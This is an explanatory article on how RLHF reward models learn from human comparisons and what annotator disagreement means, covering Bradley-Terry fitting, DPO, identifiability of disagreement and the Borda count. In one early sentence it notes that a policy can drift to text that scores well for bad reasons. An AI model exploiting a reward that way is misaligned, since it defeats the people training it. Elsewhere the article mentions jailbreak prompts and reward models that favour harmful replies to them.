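# Modelling annotator disagreement in reward learning as a mixture of rankings

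## How reward models learn from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer or check answers against a known solution, but people can still recognise the better of two answers. It helps to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The method relies on a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The people who compare or rank responses are called annotators, though another AI model sometimes replaces them. The language model being trained is called the policy and is, mathematically, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

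Annotators often disagree about which response is better, but the usual reward model combines their views into a single score for each response.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. One network learned a reward from these choices while another learned to act in ways that increased it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

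Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which gave them a starting policy. Next they sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt in a larger set, had the contractors rank them, and fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the policy generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring responses.

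That last step needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what the annotators compared, and a policy that drifts far enough can reach strange text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

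Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this procedure to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

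### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn scores from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{where } t = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

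Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, the loss for that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A reward model's loss on a comparison is about 0.1 if it gave the chosen response a 90% chance of being chosen, and about 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, and is in effect logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' scores.

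The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. This ambiguity does no harm in training a policy, because the shift doesn't change which policy maximises the penalised objective above.

The pairwise Bradley-Terry formulation remains the default reward model, though more elaborate ones exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as dominant in current practice, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most preference tuning uses it.

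Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference of two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy's own probabilities and no separate reward:

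$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning or sampling new responses. The reward is implicit in the ratio of the new policy to the old one, so DPO in this form makes the same assumption about annotators as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

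### Scores, pairwise preferences and rankings

A score is a number assigned to a single response. Reward models produce scores, and annotators sometimes do too, as when they rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. A pairwise preference records only which of two responses an annotator thinks is better. A ranking orders every response in a set from best to worst, without ties.

Scores determine a ranking if no two are equal, and a ranking determines a preference for every pair of responses in it. Neither step is reversible in general. A ranking doesn't show whether the best response is far ahead of the second or barely ahead, and a set of pairwise preferences may not fit any ranking, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

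Ratings can also miss differences that a direct comparison picks up. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate and compare the same responses for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Most training data ends up as pairs, even when annotators supplied more information. Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into all the pairs it contains, 6 for a ranking of four responses and 36 for nine. The loss then does not record that the 36 preferences came from one person. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs with just two labels, chosen and rejected.

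### Majority labels and vote shares

The contractors who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anyone who collects several votes on the same pair of responses therefore needs a rule for split votes. The standard rule, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), is to take the majority, so a 3–2 vote enters training exactly as a 5–0 vote does.

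Some datasets exclude contested pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three votes closest to one another and rounded the result to a whole number. They left pairs that rounded to 0, such as one with votes of −1, −1 and 1, out of training, which removed 22% of the samples. They also dropped 10% of the tasks because even the three closest votes were more than two points apart. They reasoned that such pairs had no confident answer and may add noise.

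Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.878 for the pairs that survived filtering. The second figure reflects the filter at least as much as the annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, followed the same procedure for a successor dataset with over 40,000 samples and more than 6,400 annotators. They explained that a wide spread of votes suggests either an "overly subjective" task or annotators who missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these very different reasons for a split vote.

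The alternative is to keep the count. The vote share $p$ is the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response of a pair to the second. Used as a training target it goes by the name of a soft label, and with $d$ for the difference between the two scores the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\,p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d).$$

The idea is as old as the method. Christiano and colleagues stored every judgement as a distribution over the two clips, and entered half and half when a contractor called them equally good. (When a contractor could not compare the clips, they discarded the pair.)

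When the target is a vote share of 0.6, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, at a gap of about 0.41. A majority label sets the target to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Other training examples and early stopping limit this in practice, but with majority labels a 60/40 pair still contributes the same gradient as a unanimous pair with the same gap.

A developer can train towards vote shares even with a single vote per pair. The loss is linear in the label, so if the dataset records one randomly chosen annotator's vote for each pair, the expected loss is the same as with the full vote share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that, in image classification, sampling one vote at a time optimises the same expected objective as training on the whole distribution of votes. Majority voting doesn't preserve this equivalence, because it overstates the more popular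 response's share. If the population is split 60/40, a majority of five randomly drawn annotators will favour the more popular response about 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

### What a 60/40 split means under Bradley-Terry

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response only one score, but it can still express disagreement because it outputs probabilities. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, a well-fitted model can predict 60%.

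One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to suppose that an annotator perceives each response's value as its score plus random noise, and picks the response with the higher total. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write the model this way in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The score is the same for all annotators, and the noise has the same distribution for every response. Under these assumptions, a 60/40 split can arise only if the two responses have nearly equal value to everyone and small random variations in judgement decide each vote. The formula cannot represent two groups, 60% who firmly prefer the first response and 40% who just as firmly prefer the second. Fang and colleagues say that the model absorbs disagreement by shrinking the margin between the scores.

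*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a related term, "hidden context", for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

The assumption is a reasonable working approximation, since many pairs are close calls and annotators have much in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in their training data. All these contractors had passed the same screening, so the small drop may not carry over to a wider public, but it suggests that a single score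 captured something they shared. Using the formula also does not commit anyone to a theory of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it a local approximation and notes that using it does not imply that human values are literally scalar.

### Two camps and three responses

The approximation can hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose half of them rank three responses to a prompt A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. This could happen if A is very brief, C is exhaustive, B lies in between, and people differ on how much they want to read.

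The first half of the annotators prefer A to B and the second half prefer B to A, so the vote splits 50/50. The votes on B against C and A against C also split 50/50. The Bradley-Terry model matches a 50/50 split only when the two responses have equal scores, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

Suppose instead that every annotator is indifferent between the three and, when asked to rank them, picks one of the six possible orders at random. The pairwise votes would be the same, so the scores would be too.

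| | Two opposed camps | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Bradley-Terry scores | all equal | all equal |
| Rank B first | 0% | 33% |
| Rank B second | 100% | 33% |

The fitted model predicts the vote share on every pair exactly, so testing it on further comparisons from the same annotators, pooled without names, would not reveal a fault. Equal scores are the right answer for someone who only wants to forecast the next anonymous vote. But when a policy is trained on them under the penalised objective, the relative probabilities of A, B and C stay where the starting policy had them, as if the annotators had expressed no view. In the first population, every annotator does have a definite favourite, and none ranks B first.

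The two populations have different rankings but the same pairwise votes. A model that assigned probabilities to whole rankings could give half its weight to A, B, C and half to C, B, A. Candidates include Plackett-Luce models, Mallows models and weighted mixtures of either. Such models have more parameters to fit and may need data that developers do not normally collect. It is also not obvious how a policy should use two opposed rankings. Should a reward model still represent a distribution over rankings, or is one score per response enough?

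## What disagreement between annotators can mean

Groups of annotators with opposing preferences can produce the same votes as annotators who are all indifferent, but only opposing preferences give a developer a reason to model more than one ranking. Real disagreement has at least four sources, and each calls for a different response.

Random error is a choice that the annotator would not reliably make again. People skim, misclick, get tired, or answer only because the form requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help.

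Annotators can disagree because of stable differences in what they prefer, in which case each would make the same choice again. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. An annotator who likes short answers would reliably pick the short one, while an annotator who wants the considerations laid out would pick the long one.

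An annotator may also have no preference to report. Two comic poems might seem equally good, which is a tie. Or one response might be more accurate and the other kinder, and the annotator cannot say how to weigh accuracy against kindness. Philosophers call such options incomparable. If the form has only two buttons, the vote in either case looks the same as one that reflects a preference.

Finally, annotators can read the task or their instructions differently. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", the model introduces itself as a database in one response, and in another it shows a command prompt and waits for input. Which is better depends on what the user meant. Instructions can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators could vote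 differently even if they wanted exactly the same things from a chatbot.

More votes will average out random error if the error is unbiased, but they will not remove differences in taste. When annotators disagree because they interpret the instruction differently, a clearer instruction may remove the disagreement.

### What people split over

The necklace and database examples come from *Diverging Preferences*, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and published at a conference in 2025. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, who could also declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted one score from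 the other to get a preference.

In one study, a pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everybody reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes.

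| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
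| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes rather than their mistakes.

The table is good evidence about how contested responses differ, but weaker evidence about why people voted as they did. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they had no repeated votes to show whether someone who chose the shorter response would do so again. Three of the researchers independently labelled a further 50 pairs from each dataset and reached a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. They agreed fairly well on the causes, but they could all have mistaken random choices for real preferences.

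The number of split pairs doesn't show whether annotators have different preferences. If annotators shared one preference and each independently had an 84% chance of picking the better response in any pair, two of them would agree on 73% of pairs, the rate among OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors. A panel of four would still split on about half the pairs.

The same researchers trained reward models on these votes and measured how strongly each model favoured one response on pairs held out of training. The figures below are the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it scored higher.

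| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

The models were almost as confident about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs they agreed on. Those trained on MultiPref's majority labels were slightly more confident about the divided pairs. Training on every vote made the models less confident about all pairs, but no better at identifying which ones people would disagree on. The Bradley-Terry formula alone does not explain this failure, since it can express a narrow margin. A model also has to predict from the text that people will disagree, and these models, which started from an 8-billion-parameter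 language model, mostly did not.

### Votes that hide a tie

When annotators can say that two responses are equally good, much of their disagreement is mild. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which a trained expert group and a second group judged 209 pairs as better, same or worse. The groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and opposite labels to 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference and the other saw none. Without the "same" option, the groups would have given opposite labels to some of those pairs.

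In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each response was acceptable, rather than compare responses. The study used 107 prompts with three responses each, and three participants judged each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the judges, so a procedure that keeps only one would discard a response that most of them accepted.

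Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that people often find several responses acceptable, but the headline figure is weak evidence that those responses reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. People can also accept two responses and still prefer one. The evidence for distinct viewpoints comes from examples such as the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question concerns the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it concerns the larger federation formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

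### Three explanations of one 50/50 vote

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which of these explanations a developer can distinguish using only the votes. Their model uses neither scores nor the Bradley-Terry formula.

Take a single pair of responses. Each annotator has a stable type $z$, which stands for everything lasting about that person that affects the judgement, including values, tastes and understanding of the task. Faced with the pair, the annotator privately arrives at $+1$ (the first response is better), $-1$ (the second is better) or $0$ (neither, whether because of a tie, a refusal to judge or incomparability). Write $a(z)$ for the chance that an annotator of type $z$ arrives at $0$, and $m(z)$ for the chance of $+1$ minus the chance of $-1$. Three quantities then describe the population:

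$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

Aggregate preference, $\mu$, is the population's average leaning, from $-1$ to $1$. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, measures how far annotators' leanings differ. It is 0 when everyone has the same leaning, even if each annotator answers inconsistently, and reaches 1 when half always choose the first response and half always choose the second. The non-binary mass, $\alpha$, is the share of judgements in which the annotator chooses neither response.

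Now give these people a form with two buttons, and suppose that anyone who arrives at $0$ tosses a fair coin. The vote share of the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$, so a 60/40 vote means $\mu = 0.2$. Unlimited anonymous votes will determine $\mu$ exactly, but they leave the other two quantities free to take any values in the region

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

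An annotator who has no preference a fraction $a$ of the time can have a lean $m$ of at most $1-a$ in either direction. Averaging over annotators gives the first bound, $|\mu| \le 1-\alpha$. Since $m$ is between $-1$ and $1$, $m^2 \le |m|$, so the average of $m^2$ is also at most $1-\alpha$. That average equals $\tau + \mu^2$, which gives the second bound.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove that each point in the region can be realised by some population. Identical annotators give a $\tau$ of zero. A population reaches the upper limit if some people always choose the first response, some always choose the second and the rest never have a preference. Combining the two constructions gives every value in between. A 60/40 vote is therefore compatible with any $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8 and, if nobody is undecided, with any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.96.

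A 50/50 vote allows the starkest contrast.

| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement $\tau$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary mass $\alpha$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote share on a two-button form | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Presses "no preference" if the form has it | 0% | 0% | 100% |

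In the first population, each person prefers one response on each occasion, but which one varies at random. A developer might collect cleaner labels for this population, keep both preferences for the second and ask a better question for the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers cannot reliably choose between these options by analysing anonymous two-way votes. Any test for telling two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, whatever the sample size.

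### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Two changes to the form recover what the votes conceal. The first is to put the same pair to the same annotator again. Code each vote as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the product of two votes is $1$ when they match and $-1$ when they differ. The chance that they differ is then half of one minus the average product. For two annotators drawn separately, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two votes by one annotator it is the average of $m^2$, which is $\mu^2 + \tau$, because both votes share that person's leaning. Hence

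$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly half the persistent disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If each of them would also have reversed 27% of their own choices when asked again, none of that disagreement was persistent. If they would never have reversed a choice, all of it was persistent, and the average $\tau$ was 0.54.

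Repeating a question cannot distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, since both groups give different answers half the time. An abstain option can, because the share of people who use it is $\alpha$. The share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second is still $\mu$. But an abstain option does not help measure $\tau$, because neither the waverers nor the people with firm preferences would use it. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeated questions and an abstain option.

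Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the populations in their proofs. For each simulated pair, the correct treatment was to clean the labels, personalise or ask for more information. A rule that used only ordinary votes did little better than guessing, and only the rule with repeats and abstentions recovered all three treatments. The simulations confirm the mathematics but do not show how real annotators behave.

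Their guarantees also require a lot of data. By their formulas, classifying one pair with 95% confidence, when its $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie 0.1 from the thresholds between treatments, takes about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated pairs of votes and 960 votes with an abstain option. These are worst-case figures, and the simulations needed far fewer, but preference datasets rarely have more than five votes per pair. It is more practical to average over many pairs. The gap formula holds for the mean, so a few repeats on each of several hundred contested pairs could be used to estimate how much persistent disagreement a dataset contains, though not which pairs have it.

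Real annotators can break the assumptions. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, which inflates $\tau$, while someone who has changed their mind deflates it. Annotators without a preference may also choose one kind of response more often than the other. Suppose half of the annotators have no preference and 70% of them pick the longer response, while the other half are evenly divided. The longer response then wins 60/40, although opinion does not favour it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that even $\mu$ cannot be recovered when the developer does not know this bias.

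The three quantities are also coarse. A single abstain button doesn't distinguish ties from incomparability, though adding a second button would. $\tau$ includes any stable difference between annotators, whether they hold different values or one of them always reads "helpful" as "informative". A large $\tau$ on its own also doesn't show which groups exist or what each prefers. Identifying those requires recovering the components of a mixture, which is a separate problem.

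### How often annotators contradict themselves

Few datasets contain repeated judgements by the same annotator. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that measured annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels. They then had 16 people label 50 items from each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label the same items again two weeks later. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

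The annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another's 66.7% of the time. Individual consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people.

Two of the tasks had two possible labels, so the gap formula applies to them. On the offensive language task, two people disagreed on 31.7% of judgements, and one person contradicted their own earlier answer on 25.6%. The gap of 6.1 points implies an average $\tau$ of about 0.12. On the other task, deciding whether a word refers to something, the figures were 23.8% and 19.5%. In both cases, roughly four fifths of the disagreement between people would have appeared between two answers from the same person. The sample is small and neither task involves comparing chatbot responses, but the result is evidence against reading every split vote as a clash of values.

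*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people judge language model responses. Ten people compared pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other judgments may have changed to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the opposite preference. Each participant judged responses to their own queries, so the study has no measure of disagreement between people on the same pairs to compare with each person's own inconsistency.

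Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing rating datasets. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated near-duplicate exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, three pairs of prompts meant the same thing in different words. About 29% of annotators' ratings on these pairs differed by more than 15 points.

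One person can hold conflicting views, as a population can, so a reversal is not always a mistake. The same researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave the same exchange clearly different ratings. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

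### The case for treating disagreement as error

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, traces the view that disagreement is mostly error to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. They assumed that every item has one true label and every annotator has their own error rate. Their algorithm estimates the labels, uses them to estimate the error rates, and repeats. This approach is sensible for questions that have a right answer, as many prompts do.

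Some recent work on reward models takes the same approach. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats noisy labels as errors that may harm a reward model if it memorises them, and estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. The estimate relies on Cleanlab, software that flags a label when a trained model gives it a low probability. Such a tool cannot distinguish a slip from an honest minority preference, because a model of the majority gives both a low probability. If chance had reversed half the labels in a dataset, they would carry no information, so an estimate that high suggests that the tool flags more than slips.

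Better support comes from the rates of self-contradiction above, and from signs that care matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read the responses they were comparing. Annotators who agreed with one another re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. The first pattern is consistent with haste causing some disagreement, and the second with the two responses being close in quality, but neither correlation proves a cause.

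Removing annotator error can change the majority's verdict if the error is not symmetric. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

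Several methods try to discard the errors and keep the rest of the disagreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) separates stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent annotators are with themselves. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while preserving systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the truth better than older methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining variation, which is in degree. For example, two annotators may both call the better response good but differ on whether the other is normal or bad. The method does not cover people who prefer opposite responses.

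The most direct test of whether disagreement is error is to have annotators label the same pair more than once. If error explains a split, people should disagree with themselves nearly as often as with each other, and an annotator's vote on one pair should not help predict their votes on others. If someone who chose the shorter answer in one pair also tends to choose shorter answers elsewhere, random error cannot fully explain the split.

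Asking annotators to label the same items again would not reveal mistakes they make consistently. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and the two responses name different algorithms, one of which is a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who knows no number theory might choose that response every time, and the error would count as persistent disagreement. A developer needs an expert to check the facts to detect such an error. Some annotators may instead consistently interpret "helpful" differently. A developer could detect this by giving some annotators a more precise definition and seeing whether their votes change, or by interviewing them about what they took the word to mean. Reading the items is a poor substitute. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked two specialists to mark each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward,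 the specialists' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47, and their labels did not predict how consistently people had answered.

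## What is lost when one reward averages over annotators

When annotators have lasting differences, a single reward score has to combine their preferences. The argument that it does this badly has three premises. First, annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't record. Second, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons therefore ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Third, the response that the Borda count ranks first can have a lower average value to those annotators than one of its rivals. Few people dispute the first premise, and the second is a theorem. The third is true of some populations, so the argument's importance depends on how often it holds, how much average value is lost when it does, and whether average value is the right standard.

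### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of a response $y$ as $u(y,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. This context can include the annotator's identity, the date, a momentary lapse of attention, and the criterion in the annotator's instructions. The reward model does not receive $z$, so it has to combine the values from every context in which people judged the response into one score.

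They studied the effect of differing criteria with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In the original data, the prompt usually indicated which criterion applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

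The relabelling shows where the premise stops applying. If the text reveals which judgement is called for, a single reward model can score the response accordingly, and nothing is lost. For example, if a student tells a chatbot what their family earns, the reward model can take that income into account. Information is lost when annotators' judgements differ for reasons that don't appear in the prompt or the response.

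### From pooled votes to the Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda promoted the rule in the 18th century as a way to run elections. For reward learning, fix a prompt and let $D$ be the pool, meaning the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of being preferred to a response from the pool:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

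where $P(y \succ y')$ is the vote share and a draw of $y$ itself counts as a tie, worth one half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons orders responses exactly by this quantity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. At the scores that minimise the loss, a small change to any one score $r(y)$ makes no difference, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. That derivative is

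$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big].$$

The right-hand side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, and it increases with $r(y)$ because $\sigma$ is increasing. One response therefore scores higher than another if and only if it has a higher Borda count. The fit can be wrong about individual pairs as long as each response's predicted win rate against the whole pool is right.

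Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. These early versions assumed that the votes came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the Borda order is the same as the order of the true scores. The newer result drops that assumption, but it still requires unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models share parameters across millions of prompts, so the theorem describes the goal of training rather than its exact result.

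In the same work, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a second identity, which shows that the Borda count leaves out how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. If annotators always choose the response they value more and all responses are equally common in the pool, a response's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's own ranking. Someone who finds a response slightly better than all the others and someone whose life it would change both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its Borda count.

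Averaging over annotators favours responses that few people rank low. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and report the classic complaint that such a rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be part of the reason chatbots feel like "the safe average", along with safety training. This is a prediction from the theorem and may not explain why any particular chatbot is bland.

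### Where the Borda count and average reward part

The usual standard of comparison is average reward, the mean over annotators of the value each one places on a response. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it by arguing that widely accepted axioms lead to adding up utilities. Shirali and colleagues justify it by noting that comparisons never determine the zero point of anyone's scale. Shifting one person's scale can change who counts as worst off, so a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off person" has no definite answer. They show that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids this problem, and equal weights are the natural default.

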